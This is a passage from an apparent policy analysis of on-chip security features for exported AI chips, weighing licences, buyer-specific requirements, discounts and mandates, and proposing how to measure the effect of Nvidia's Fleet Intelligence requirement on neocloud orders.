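The November rule abolished the exemption that Burga wanted to reform, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Burga's idea could still work with the licences the same rule introduced for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. Officials deciding on these licences are to consider national security and how well the country enforces export controls. The National Law Review mentions no credit for on-chip security features. If officials approved chips with a location check automatically and took 90 days over others, a neocloud renting out chips at $3 an hour could avoid losing up to $6,480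 in revenue per chip by buying chips with the check. That is far more than a location check costs any lawful buyer in the table.

Governments could also vary the features by buyer. O'Gara and colleagues want governance to focus on the few developers that train with 100,000 or more advanced chips, and to exempt start-ups and academics. If only clusters of more than 10,000 chips had meters, the hospital would save the $1,500 that metering costs it. This would keep hospitals as buyers, though they were the easiest to keep anyway. Frontier developers, who have the most to lose from metering, would still have to accept it.

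Scaling requirements by destination is harder on honest buyers, because a bank in Kuala Lumpur can't simply move to a lower-risk country. Burga chose his high-risk countries partly from modelling, and suggests revising the list as location data shows where chips go missing. Countries could then come off the list, which should make the list easier to accept.

Discounts can be an expensive way to keep state buyers. If a chip has location verification and licensing and an advantage of $3,000, the state needs a discount of $3,500 to stay. It would need no discount if the chip had location verification only. Suppose the seller has orders for 100,000 chips, of which states would buy 10,000. If it can't limit the discount to states, it gives up $350 million to keep those 10,000 sales, or $35,000 for each one, on a chip that costs $40,000. A discount for states alone would cost $35 million, but other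 buyers would soon ask for the same.

The last method is to require the feature of every vendor, so that no buyer can get an American chip without it. The Chip Security Act would do this for exports. The text that Rehman quotes covers chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so domestic buyers would be exempt. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass. He campaigns on the issue, so his estimate may be optimistic.

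A mandate keeps buyers by leaving them with a worse fallback, but they dislike the features as much as before. It can't bind Huawei, and buyers who stay only because they have no alternative have a reason to look for one. Burga thinks a blanket requirement is reasonable for timed location checks, which use functions already on the chip, but warns that it could backfire for features that still need years of research. A mandate limited to location verification, combined with faster export licences for chips that have it, seems best because it would keep buyers for now and give them less reason to leave later.

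### What Nvidia's new requirement could teach

Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States has created something close to an experiment. Other buyers don't have to install it. A researcher could compare how orders change in the two groups:

effect = (change in orders from covered buyers) − (change in orders from exempt buyers)

If orders from foreign neoclouds fell by 4% while those from exempt buyers rose by 8%, the estimated effect of the requirement would be a fall of 12 percentage points. The exempt buyers' orders show how the neoclouds' orders would probably have changed without the requirement, provided nothing else affected only one of the groups.

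Much else changed around the time of Nvidia's announcement. The rule on remote access took effect 11 days earlier, and it burdens companies that rent out chips most. The five countries that need new licences include several where neoclouds are growing. Operators in Southeast Asia that wanted partner status had also come under pressure to enrol earlier.

The clearest test would compare European neoclouds that have no Chinese customers with European enterprises that run their own machines. The researcher should count new orders and cancellations rather than deliveries, because chips delivered this winter may have been ordered long before the announcement. The count should not start until Nvidia begins to enforce the requirement.

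Nvidia has the order data but may never publish it. The Commerce Department will have some data for the five newly restricted countries, because suppliers must send it monthly reports of the chips they sell to American-owned companies there, and everyone else has to apply for a licence. But the other rules make the comparison hardest in those countries.

A fall in orders would include diverters as well as honest operators who mind the check. Looking separately at neoclouds that had already passed a site inspection would help tell them apart. If orders held steady, the check would be less of a burden to most neoclouds than losing access to Nvidia chips, but it could still be a heavy one, because chips are so scarce that the loss may be enormous. Orders from neoclouds that already run some AMD chips and could easily buy more would be better evidence. If they kept ordering from Nvidia as before,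 the location check would probably bother them very little.
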